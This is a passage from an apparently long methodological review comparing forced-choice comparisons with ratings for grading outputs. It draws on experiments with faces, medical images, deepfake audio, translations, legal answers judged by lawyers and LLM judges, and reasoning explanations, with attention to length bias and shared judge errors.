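With both methods, the full version of the software had a larger advantage over the version without text than over the version without sound. The methods agreed less on the order of individual videos, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.46, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66 if the scores are normally distributed. But two averages with reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.77 can't be expected to correlate above √(0.62 × 0.77), or about 0.69, even when they measure the same thing. Noise could therefore account for most of the mismatch, though this calculation is rough because some videos had more than 12 judges and the same people used both methods.

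In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019), 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces. They rated each face from 1 to 9, and in another part of the session they picked the most and least attractive faces from sets of five. Across all participants, the scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.99.

Individual participants' best-worst choices predicted their later rankings better than their ratings did. Everyone finished by ranking a few sets of three faces, and the best-worst choices were the better predictor in all six sets. As Burton and colleagues acknowledge, ranking three faces is more like picking the best and worst of five than like giving scores. They therefore ran a second study in which 332 people judged the faces' distinctiveness in two sessions several days apart, and best-worst scores were again more consistent than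 ratings.

In this experiment too, the two methods collected different amounts of information. Each participant rated a face once but saw it in five best-worst sets. Picking the best and worst of five faces also gives the order within seven of the ten possible pairs, so 30 sets give 210 pairwise results, compared with 30 ratings. Having participants rate every face five times would better test whether choosing itself helps.

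### When experts rank alike but label differently

Doctors decide which premature babies to treat for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina, partly by looking for "plus disease", an abnormality of the retinal blood vessels. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues gave 34 images to six experts, each with at least ten years of experience. When the experts labelled the images as normal, pre-plus or plus, the mean weighted kappa between them was only 0.27, and for one pair it was 0.06. When they compared images in pairs to say which showed more severe disease, the resulting rankings had a mean correlation of 0.84.

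These two figures overstate the benefit of comparing images, because a kappa and a correlation can differ widely on the same scores, as in the earlier example of the six outputs. The more informative figure is the correlation of 0.92 between the ranking from comparisons and the ranking from the experts' averaged labels. Averaging the labels produced nearly the same order of severity as the comparisons, even though the experts often disagreed on how to label individual images.

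This is probably because the experts put the boundaries in different places. *SmartPlus*, which describes a computer program for scoring the severity of plus disease, attributes experts' disagreement mainly to their different cut-points. In signal detection terms, their criteria differ, which is the problem that forced choice removes best. Among the HealthBench physicians, by contrast, leniency explained very little of the disagreement. An evaluator can find out which case applies by having several graders label the same outputs and checking whether some use the severe labels consistently more often.

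Two experts may agree that one baby's vessels look worse than another's and still disagree about whether either baby has plus disease, so a doctor can't decide which babies to treat from agreement on the ranking alone.

For both the faces and the eye images, forced choice gave higher consistency than ratings and nearly the same order. An evaluator who uses forced choice therefore needs fewer graders, but a large enough group giving ratings would have found the same order. If many graders have rated two sets of AI outputs and the average ratings don't differ, these experiments give little reason to expect that forced choice will find a difference.

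These experiments don't rule out that forced choice can detect small differences that ratings miss. A correlation of 0.99 across 30 faces depends mostly on the large differences between attractive and unattractive faces, and two faces in the middle could swap places without changing it much. An evaluator comparing two versions of the same AI model is usually interested in small differences like this. The high correlations also come from averages, and observer 5's ratings lost information that the same person's choices kept.

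### How the choice of pairs changes agreement

Graders agree more on pairs that are further apart, so researchers can get almost any level of agreement by choosing the pairs. Suppose that two graders are each right with probability p, that their mistakes are independent, and that the correct answer is equally often the first and the second output. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance agreement is 50%, so

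kappa = (2p − 1)²

The table converts the distance between two outputs into a kappa, using the accuracy formula for forced choice. The graders are equally good in every row.

| Distance between the outputs (d′) | Accuracy of each grader | Kappa between two graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.93 |

Graders agree more when outputs differ more, whether they make forced choices or give ratings. Many evaluators would overlook this and misread a kappa of 0.08 as a sign that the graders were useless or the question meaningless, and a kappa of 0.93 as proof of an excellent method. Comparing the two methods is fair only if they are used on the same outputs or on outputs that differ equally.

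In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described images, answering ten questions with each of three methods. They rated single captions from 1 to 5, chose between two captions that belonged to different images, and chose between two captions for the same image. To make the methods comparable, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices and dropped the ties.

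| Task | Average gap between the two captions | Agreement between judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, different images | 2.57 | 95% | 0.85 |
| Choices, same image | 1.16 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Ratings turned into choices | 1.39 | 85% | 0.69 |

The gaps come from the average scores that other people had given the captions in an existing dataset. The 1.39 is the average gap over all 45 pairs of the ten rated captions, before ties were dropped. The questions behind the kappa of 0.85 were easy, because no two captions in that task were closer than 1.9 points on a five-point scale. Minni and colleagues give these wide gaps as one reason for the high agreement.

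Comparing 0.85 with 0.69 therefore overstates the benefit of choosing. The same-image task is a better test because its gaps were somewhat smaller than those between the rated captions, yet agreement was still higher. Dropping ties also raised agreement on the ratings, since people tend to give equal scores to captions that are hard to tell apart. The result favours forced choice, but it depends on very few answers. In the different-images task, 78 of the 80 answers matched the majority, and the two exceptions came from the same person. The same-image task had four exceptions, so a few careless clicks could reverse the order of the kappas.

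Minni and colleagues call the dataset's average scores the "ground truth", and in all 20 comparisons most of the eight judges chose the higher-scoring caption. But those scores are other people's opinions. If people generally prefer captions that mention colours, those captions will get higher scores in the dataset and the eight judges will choose them too, so the match won't show whether they describe the images better.

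### Checking judgments against a measurement

Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, used photographs of 82 men whose grip strength they had measured, so they could check judgments of strength against an independent measure. In the laboratory version of the study, 56 students rated each man's strength on a seven-point scale and also picked the stronger man in 82 random pairs. The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Elo method, averaged over many random orders of the comparisons, and with a Bradley-Terry model.

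The scores from ratings and from choices correlated at 0.96. Ratings correlated with measured grip strength at 0.40, compared with 0.44 for the Elo scores and 0.45 for the Bradley-Terry scores. With only 82 men, these differences could be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues also report that choices from half of the participants gave results comparable to ratings from all of them, and conclude that forced choice needs fewer people. But each choice involved two photographs, so half of the participants looked at as many photographs when choosing as all of them did when rating. The model predicts comparable results from the same number of photographs when the two items in a pair share little. Participants responded about two thirds faster when choosing, but the photographs were on screen for two seconds before the question appeared, so the response times probably leave out much of the time spent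 looking.

It is also unclear whether the students were judging strength or body size. The researchers had measured each man's height, weight, shoulders, chest and arms and combined these into a score for body size. This score had a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings and 0.65 with the Elo scores, higher than measured strength had with either. Bigger men tend to be stronger, and the correlation between size and grip strength was 0.46. When body size is held constant, the correlation of grip strength with the ratings falls to about 0.17, and with the Elo scores to about 0.21.

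The students seem to have judged strength largely by size. Grip is only one kind of strength, so this calculation may understate how well they judged it. Still, they relied on size about equally with both methods, and forced choice did not make their judgments much more specific to strength than ratings did.

A test is cleaner when the researchers create the differences themselves, because they know the correct order. For *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment* (2015), Phelps, Naeger and colleagues blurred one chest X-ray by different amounts to make ten images. Readers judged sharpness by comparing pairs and by scoring each image from 1 to 10. The researchers measured accuracy with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if the readers' values match the true ones exactly.

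| Method | Concordance with true sharpness |
|---|---|
| Scores | 0.83 |
| Scores, after readers repeated the task | 0.87 |
| Scores, with reference images available | 0.91 |
| Scores turned into ranks | 0.99 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1.0 |

Comparing pairs gave perfect results, but converting the ordinary scores to ranks did almost as well without extra judgments. The readers had seen which images were sharper but had used the 1-to-10 scale unevenly. This supports the suspicion that part of the improvement in the CT experiment came from ranking. The task was also very easy, with one image and one kind of blur, so pairwise comparison could improve on ranked scores by only 0.01.

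Reference images closed nearly half of the gap between plain scores and pairwise comparison. Hoeijmakers and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that reference images add little, and they gave their observers none, which may have made their CT ratings worse. Graders of AI outputs could similarly look at a few example answers with agreed scores while they rate.

In theory, ratings have the advantage of recording how large a difference is, but observers may not be able to report the size accurately. Hoeijmakers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mantiuk and others on the quality of photographs and videos, in which pairwise comparison was the most accurate of four methods. Asking observers to rate on a continuous scale how much the two images differed did not improve the results.

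### Telling synthetic voices from real ones

The speech deepfake experiment in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) is closer to detecting deception. A speech deepfake is a recording in which software imitates a person's voice. The researchers took recordings of one woman reading in English and another in Mandarin, and made fake versions of the same sentences with a speech model trained on each voice. They randomly assigned 529 listeners to one of two tasks. About half heard 20 single clips and said whether each was real or fake. The others heard 20 pairs, each with one real and one fake clip in random order, and said which was fake.

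Listeners who heard single clips were right 70.4% of the time, identifying 73.0% of the fake clips and 67.8% of the real ones. Listeners who heard pairs were right 85.6% of the time. The researchers knew which clips were fake, so the improvement is in accuracy as well as agreement.

The model predicts about half of this gain. The listeners called 73.0% of fake clips and 32.2% of real clips fake. The z-values are 0.613 and −0.462, so d′ is about 1.07. The formula Φ(d′/√2) then predicts an accuracy of about 78% for pairs, a gain of 7 points. Forced choice raised accuracy by 15 points, so the other 8 or so need another explanation.

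A second estimate leads to the same conclusion. The listeners also rated their confidence, and Mai and colleagues used these ratings to calculate how often a random fake clip would get a higher "fake" score than a random real one. The result was 74% for listeners without preparation and 76% for those who had first heard five deepfakes. If listeners judged a pair by forming a separate impression of each clip and picking the more suspicious one, their accuracy should have been about the same.

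Individual listeners may have had very different criteria for calling a clip fake, which could explain why accuracy was 86% instead of 78%. If some were suspicious and others trusting, their biases would cancel in the average but still make d′ look smaller than it was. A standard deviation of about 1 in their criteria would be enough to account for the whole difference. A general tendency to call clips real or fake can't explain it, because listeners called 52% of the single clips fake and 49% of them were, so the group's average criterion was close to the best possible one.

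Another explanation is that both clips in a pair contained the same sentence. They also shared a voice, but so did the single clips, at least within each language, so the repeated sentence was the main thing that pairing added. Some sentences may sound stilted whoever reads them, and a listener who hears both versions can ignore this. A correlation of about 0.5 between a listener's impressions of the two clips would explain the observed accuracy. Hearing the same words twice may also help listeners notice the exact syllable where the synthetic voice goes wrong, which would raise d′ itself.

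Testing pairs of different sentences in the same voice would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell to about 78%, the shared sentence would be responsible. If it stayed near 86%, differences between the listeners' criteria would be the better explanation. The answer matters for AI evaluation because two answers to the same prompt are worded differently and can also differ in length, structure and tone. The two clips in this experiment differed only in whether a person or a machine had spoken, so the gain for text would probably be smaller than 15 points.

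The extra accuracy more than made up for the extra listening. The table uses the same test as before, which measures how much material is needed to show that listeners can tell real from fake at all. The figures are approximate because the samples are small.

| Task | Accuracy | Judgments needed | Clips heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clips | 70% | 45 | 45 |
| Pairs, as the model predicts | 78% | 23 | 46 |
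| Pairs, as observed | 86% | 13 | 26 |

At the predicted accuracy, pairs would have saved no listening. At the observed accuracy they saved about 40% of it.

The results also show that an agreement score can mislead. If we assume that all the clips were equally hard and that listeners made independent mistakes, two people judging the same clips would have a kappa of about 0.17 for single clips and about 0.51 for pairs. An evaluator who saw a kappa of 0.17 might throw the judgments away, although the listeners were right 70% of the time.

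Averaging makes those judgments much more accurate. When Mai and colleagues averaged the scores from everyone who had heard a clip, a random fake clip scored higher than a random real one about 95% of the time. A group judging single clips therefore did better than one person comparing pairs, though a group comparing pairs might have done better still.

Mai and colleagues also calculated an accuracy weighted by confidence, in which a pure guess counts as 50%, and found that presenting clips in pairs raised it by almost 30 points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Their model's estimate of this score for single clips is about 50%, the same as guessing every time. Listeners who were right 70% of the time could score that low only if they had almost no confidence in any answer or were more confident when they were wrong. The plain percentages are a safer basis for comparing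 the two tasks.

Other kinds of help did much less than pairing. Hearing five deepfakes beforehand raised the confidence-weighted score by about 4 points with either method. Replaying clips was not associated with better answers, and listeners did not improve over the 20 questions, though they got no feedback. They mentioned pauses, tone and intonation both when they correctly recognised a real voice and when they mistook one for a fake, so an evaluator can't assume that a grader who gives a sensible reason has made the right choice.

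Every pair contained exactly one fake, and the listeners knew it. The experiment had no null pairs, such as two real recordings of the same sentence. Given two real recordings, listeners would have had to call one fake, and the researchers would have learned which features of a real voice attract suspicion. Mai and colleagues also point out that people who receive a suspicious phone call don't have a genuine recording of the same words to compare it with. Evaluators of AI outputs can usually generate a second answer, but they often don't know whether either answer is honest.

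The 73% detection rate comes from fakes made with older technology. Mai and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and expected newer voices to be harder to detect. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people and found that fake political speeches were harder to recognise when the best text-to-speech software of the time supplied the voice than when an actor did. They did not compare single clips with pairs. If better software reduced d′ from 1.07 to 0.3 and the impressions of the two clips in a pair still had a correlation of 0.5, listeners would be right about 56% of the time with single clips and 62% with pairs, and the advantage of pairing would be less than half of what it was in 2023.

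## Experiments in which people graded written text both ways

Written answers take longer to judge than images or short recordings. Few experiments have had people grade text with both ratings and comparisons, and most of those have no right answer to check against. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has one because the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the texts before asking practising lawyers to judge them.

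### Legal work at three planted levels

The researchers took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to write questions for a new client who faces a lawsuit, and another is to write a contract clause that favours the client more. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The three prompts differed only in the level they specified for six qualities, including completeness, precision and nuance.

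The researchers could have planted larger differences. With some methods they tried, such as using AI models of different sizes, an LLM judge agreed with the planted order up to 90% of the time. They chose a harder version, in which the judge preferred excellent answers to good ones 69% of the time and good answers to intermediate ones 67% of the time.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Each worked through the tasks in random order, alternating between rubric scoring and pairwise comparison. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one answer from each level against a rubric legal experts had written for that task, with points for required content and deductions for mistakes. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw one answer from each level, in all three possible pairs, and picked one from each pair. No lawyer did the same task both ways. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores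 and made 1,530 choices.

These were forced choices, since the website had no option for a tie and the lawyers had instructions to follow even a slight preference. The lawyers chose the answer they preferred, and nobody asked them which was more complete or more precise, so the experiment can't show how well forced choice detects a named property.

| Result | Rubric scores | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
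| Correct orderings, per judgment | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the planted order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 min | 1.9 min |

In the first row, a rubric ordering is correct if the answer from the higher level got the higher score, and a tie counts as half.

### How pooling widens the gap

Forced choice was only 13 percentage points more accurate per judgment, but its rank correlation was 0.908, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. The correlations are so far apart because they describe pooled judgments. For each task, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the lawyers' choices into one strength per level, and they averaged the rubric scores for each level. They then compared the order of the three levels under each method with the planted order. Leaving ties aside, a task scores 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring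 levels are swapped, −0.5 if two of the three pairs are the wrong way round, and −1 if all three are. Random orders average 0.

About 17 lawyers judged each task with each method. If their judgments are independent and a majority vote decides each pair, the majority will be right about 93% of the time when each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. The pooled results were close to these predictions.

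| Pair of levels | Tasks in the right order, rubric scores | Tasks in the right order, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 18 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Excellent above good | 16 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Across the three rows, pooled choices were right 91% of the time and pooled rubric scores 57%. None of the rubric results differs significantly from chance, which would be about 15 correct tasks per row.

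On the same assumptions, about 300 lawyers would have to score each task with the rubric for the majority to be right 93% of the time. Even that many might not be enough. If a rubric gives "good" answers a higher average score than "excellent" ones, adding lawyers makes the wrong order more certain.

The lawyers' pooled choices were accurate even though the lawyers often disagreed. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and two lawyers favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, a kappa of about 0.11. Two independent judgments that are each right 66.9% of the time would agree almost exactly as often (55.7%, from p² + (1 − p)²).

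Part of the disagreement arose because the researchers generated 50 versions of each answer per level, so two lawyers on the same task usually read different texts. On the 206 occasions when lawyers scored the same text with a rubric, their agreement score was 0.442. The researchers warn against comparing this figure with the agreement on choices, but it shows that lawyers can agree moderately well on rubric scores that hardly reflect the planted order.

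### Why the rubric scores did so badly

Under the signal detection model, comparing one lawyer's scores for the three answers should work at least as well as choosing, if scoring adds little noise. Noise alone could explain a fall from 66.9% to 54.2% only if scoring added about 16 times the variance of the lawyers' impressions. Agreement of 0.442 would be surprising with that much noise, unless that agreement mostly reflects differences between tasks. The rubric scores more likely measured something other than what guided the lawyers' choices.

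The individual rubric items provide some support for this. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single item, both got the same number of points about three quarters of the time. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so when the points differed, the excellent answer got more only 57% of the time. A rubric had 13 items on average, so two answers typically differed on about three of them.

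Scores didn't bunch at the top of the scale, and removing the deductions changed little. The content of the rubrics may matter more. Of the 84 items the researchers examined from five rubrics, 80% matched one of the six planted qualities, mostly completeness. For example, if an item awards a point for mentioning a filing deadline, an answer that only lists the deadline earns the same point as one that explains what happens if the client misses it.

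*JudgmentBench* therefore changed two things at once, because lawyers making choices saw two answers instead of one and judged overall quality instead of checking a list. Lawyers giving each answer a single overall score might have recovered the planted order just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, came closer to separating the two changes. They had professional translators judge machine translations of news in three ways. In the usual method, a translator sees one translation and marks every error with its type and severity. In the side-by-side method, the translator does the same for two translations of one passage. In the third method, the translator marks no errors and only says whether the two translations are about the same or one is better or much better.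 The same three translators judged each passage with all three methods.

| Result | Errors marked, one translation | Errors marked, two translations | Choice between two, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
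| Time per translation, compared with the usual method | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

To calculate alpha, Song and colleagues reduced every judgment to "first is better", "second is better" or "tie", which makes the three methods comparable. Choosing the better translation without marking errors saved a lot of time but barely raised agreement. Agreement rose most when graders marked errors in detail while seeing two translations at once, but the gain was large only for English to German.

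The error marks also show one source of noise in single ratings. When two translations of a passage contained the same mistake, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it in the same place in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. With both translations on the screen, the figures rose to 67.5% and 79%. A translator who penalises a mistake in one translation but overlooks it in the other records a difference in quality that isn't there, which probably explains why the usual method produced so few ties.

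Some of this improvement had causes other than direct comparison, because consistency also rose for pairs of translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that judging translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards. But they collected the single ratings in 2023 and the side-by-side judgments in 2024, so another year of practice may also have helped.

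An evaluator usually wants to know which of two systems is better. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of translation systems, chosen because an automatic measure had rated the systems in each pair similar in quality. At the 5% level, error marks showed a significant difference in six pairs, whether translators saw one translation or two at a time, and plain choices showed a significant difference in eight pairs. For Chinese to English, choices distinguished the systems in two pairs with similarly worded translations where single ratings had not. This fits the model, which predicts the largest gain when two outputs share a lot.

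The English to German results were the opposite. Choices showed no significant difference between the systems in either of the two similarly worded pairs, although single ratings had shown one in one of the pairs. Nobody knows which system in each pair was better, so the extra differences that choices showed could be real or reflect a shared taste for a certain style. For the same reason, this experiment shows that choices were much cheaper than error marks, but not whether they were more accurate.

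### Length in the legal experiment

Length is the most obvious cue the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could have used. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of pairs the higher-level answer was longer. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have appeared almost perfectly accurate. The lawyers picked the higher-level answer only 66.9% of the time, so they didn't always choose the longer one, but a weaker preference for long answers would have been enough to produce their results.

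The lawyers also worked too fast to read closely. Going by the published gaps and ratios in length, the three answers to a typical task totaled very roughly 4,000 to 5,000 words. At 1.9 minutes per choice, a lawyer spent about six minutes on all three comparisons. A person skimming can tell which answer is longer much more easily than which has the better legal analysis.

The size of the length difference had little effect. Lawyers picked the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. The researchers suggest that lawyers may respond to which answer is longer, not to how much longer it is.

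To test the effect of length, the researchers made the weaker answer in a pair the longer one. They kept the excellent answer and had the AI model rewrite the intermediate one, requesting the same quality as before. The new answer had to exceed the excellent one by about as many words as the old one had fallen short. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,200, for example, the new intermediate answer would have about 2,800. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, having already judged the original versions.

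| Pair | Pairs judged | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the weaker answer was longer, the lawyers chose it more often than the excellent one. The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes:

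share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 70.3 − 43.7, so L is 13.3 percentage points. Adding the lines gives 2Q = 70.3 + 43.7 − 100, so Q is 7.0 points. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is therefore associated with length. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q, and they don't account for similarities between pairs from the same task.

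The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful, because an AI model that writes 1,600 extra words may add useful analysis or padding. Suppose the extra text improved the weaker answers and this alone took 5 points from the excellent answers. The true values would then be 10.8 points for length and 9.5 for the remainder. If padding made the weaker answers worse by the same amount, the true values would be 15.8 and 4.5. Length can also be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer has to cover exceptions and unusual cases. The split therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the lawyers' advantage was bias.

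The headline result depends heavily on how the researchers built the answers. With length balanced, the model estimates that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time. A majority of 17 independent lawyers would then be right about 72% of the time, rather than 93%. Comparing this 57.0% with the 54.2% for rubric scores doesn't establish that forced choice has almost no advantage left, because the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubrics that mostly reward completeness may also benefit from length.

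Two further results make it harder to treat the planted order as the truth about quality. First, a statistical model that used only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings, predicted lawyers' choices on new tasks with an AUC of 0.67. (AUC is the chance that a method scores a random item of one kind above a random item of another, so guessing gives 0.5.) Second, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the answer from the higher level 74% of the time, while those with at least twenty years did so only 56% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers. They may have been less impressed by long answers, or they may have had a different idea of good work from the one in the prompt.

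### Agreement about something other than the right answer

Researchers can also check forced choice with texts that argue for an answer that is either right or wrong. Alexandru Marcoci, who led the test of the US intelligence services' rubric, did this in a later study with Webb and colleagues, *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023). Teams solved 17 problems, including logic puzzles, probability questions and estimates, and wrote explanations of their answers. Graders then saw two explanations for the same problem and picked the team that had justified its answer better, with no ties. This is a property question because it names the quality of the reasoning.

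The graders were 218 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and six people with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning. When one answer was more accurate than the other, the Mechanical Turk workers picked its explanation 62.2% of the time. The experts, who judged only nine of the problems, did so 74.4% of the time. These figures show that people without training or a rubric can detect something related to correctness. They don't show whether forced choice is better than ratings, because nobody rated the explanations one at a time.

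Graders agreed with one another more often than their accuracy can explain. Two workers picked the same explanation 70.6% of the time (kappa about 0.41), and two experts did so 81.0% of the time (kappa about 0.62). If correctness were the only thing graders had in common, workers would have agreed about 59% of the time and experts about 74%, even allowing for some problems being easier to judge than others. The rest of their agreement must come from other features of the explanations. Some of these may be legitimate reasons to prefer an explanation, since a team can reason well and still get the answer wrong.

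One pair of answers published by Marcoci and colleagues shows how a wrong answer can look better argued. In the problem, 20% of group A and 60% of the equally large group B have a flying licence, and the task is to work out how likely it is that someone without a licence belongs to group A. One team set out Bayes' theorem over several lines and arrived at 25%, because it overlooked that the person had no licence. The other team counted 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly answered 67% in a few short sentences. On this problem, experts picked the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

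Length again explains some, but not all, of the choices. Across the nine problems that both groups judged, an explanation's word count correlated with the accuracy of its answer at 0.27. The share of comparisons an explanation won correlated with accuracy at 0.34 among workers and 0.41 among experts, so graders did somewhat better than word count alone. Marcoci and colleagues left out the many pairs with two equally accurate answers when they calculated accuracy. Those pairs could have served as null pairs to show how often graders pick the longer explanation when neither answer is more accurate.

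Marcoci and colleagues also used their data to simulate a shortcut similar to the sorting program in the CT experiment, which ranked scans without showing observers every pair. When one randomly chosen worker decided each comparison, the order had an average correlation of 0.58 with the order from all workers and all pairs. With a majority of three workers, the correlation was 0.91. For experts, it rose from 0.47 with one to 0.94 with two. Sorting saves many comparisons, but evaluators who use it need more than one grader per pair.

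A small test by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, shows an even wider gap between agreement and detection. They were studying whether AI models are misled by misinformation, and had other models write thousands of short texts. An LLM judge accepted texts that seemed believable and likely to spread, and rejected the rest. To check whether people also found the accepted texts more trustworthy, two annotators rated the trustworthiness of 180 single texts from 1 to 5. They also compared 200 pairs of texts, each pair on the same topic, and said which text seemed more trustworthy, with ties allowed.

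| Result | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.351 | 0.786 |
| AUC against the LLM judge | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| p-value for preferring accepted texts | 0.038 | 0.10 |

Comparing texts in pairs more than doubled the annotators' kappa, but it hardly changed how well their judgments matched those of the LLM judge. The judge had accepted one text and rejected the other in 56 pairs. Both annotators picked the same winner in 46 of these, and their choice was the accepted text in 29 of the 46, or 63%. Counting the other ten pairs as half right lowers the figure to 61%. There are too few pairs to tell whether either method matches the judge better.

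Differences in strictness explain only part of the low kappa on ratings. One annotator's ratings averaged 3.53 and the other's 2.75, but the rank correlation between them, which ignores strictness, was still just 0.44. If each annotator had chosen the text they rated higher, they would have agreed on about 65% of random pairs, yet they agreed on 87% of the pairs they compared. The pairs may have contained texts that were easy to tell apart, or seeing two texts on one topic may have helped the annotators notice the same things.

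The annotators' choices had little to do with the LLM judge's decisions and may have had nothing to do with truth. When Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 of the accepted texts, they found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The annotators' kappa of 0.786 therefore measures how much two people agree on which text sounds more trustworthy, and an evaluator can't use it to estimate how often those people would spot a lie.

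## Language models as graders: scores against comparisons

Evaluators increasingly use LLM judges because a model can grade thousands of outputs quickly and cheaply. Only some of the reasons for using forced choice with human graders apply to these judges. Comparison helps human graders partly because their criteria differ from person to person and shift over time. A single model that grades each output in a fresh prompt has neither problem, because its instructions stay the same and earlier outputs can't influence it. But it may still give nearly every output the same score, and comparing two answers to the same prompt can remove the influence of features they share.

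### Errors that judges have in common

Averaging the judgments of human graders improves accuracy because their mistakes are partly independent. LLM judges learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose d′ is 0.5, so that one grader choosing between two outputs is right 64% of the time. If ten graders had independent noise and the evaluator averaged their impressions, accuracy would rise to 87%. If half of the noise variance were common to all ten, accuracy would rise only to 68%, and adding more graders could not raise it above about 69%.

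LLM judges do seem to agree with each other more than with human experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on counterspeech, or replies that argue against a hateful message. Experts had already scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use. When the models compared two replies to the same message, with ties allowed, OLMo 2 32B agreed with the other eleven models at a mean kappa of 0.390, but with the experts at only 0.107.

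The gap was wider for some pairs of models. On coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.764 with each other, while their kappas with the experts were 0.214 and 0.181. If the two models agreed only because each partly agreed with the experts, their kappa would have been about 0.214 × 0.181, or 0.04. This calculation is exact only for two evenly balanced labels, and the task had three. Noise in the experts' scores may explain part of the gap, because it lowers a model's agreement with the experts but not with another model. Still, an evaluator who added a second LLM judge as a check would have seen a high kappa and learned very little about whether either judge was right.

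Models can also differ in strictness. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five LLM judges scored 950 pieces of creative text from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.586 for quality, but two judges ranked a pair of texts in opposite orders in only 2.9% to 8.4% of comparisons. That rate is low partly because a five-point scale produces many ties, which can't count as opposite rankings. Forced choice would probably raise agreement between such judges, but it wouldn't correct the errors they share.

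### Eight judges on the legal tasks

The strongest evidence for comparisons comes from *JudgmentBench*, in which eight LLM judges repeated the lawyers' work with both methods. All eight recovered the planted order more often by comparing outputs than by scoring them. The table gives the share of correct orderings per judgment for the lawyers and five of the models.

| Grader | Rubric scores | Forced choice |
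|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |

Three of these models beat the lawyers by a wide margin, but this may not make them better judges of legal work, since the higher-level answer was almost always the longer one. When the researchers predicted choices from surface features alone, the AUC was 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 0.67 for the lawyers, and graders with a higher AUC were also more accurate. Three graders are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if graders relied on length and layout to recover the planted order. The researchers tested the length reversal, which turned the lawyers against the excellent answers, only on human graders. The two Claude models may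 have had a further advantage, because another Claude model wrote the answers and they may apply a similar standard for "excellent".

GPT-5.4's rubric scores put the answers in the wrong order more often than the right one, mostly because the rubrics deduct points for each instance of a mistake. A longer answer therefore has more chances to lose points.

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
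|---|---|---|---|
| Points awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

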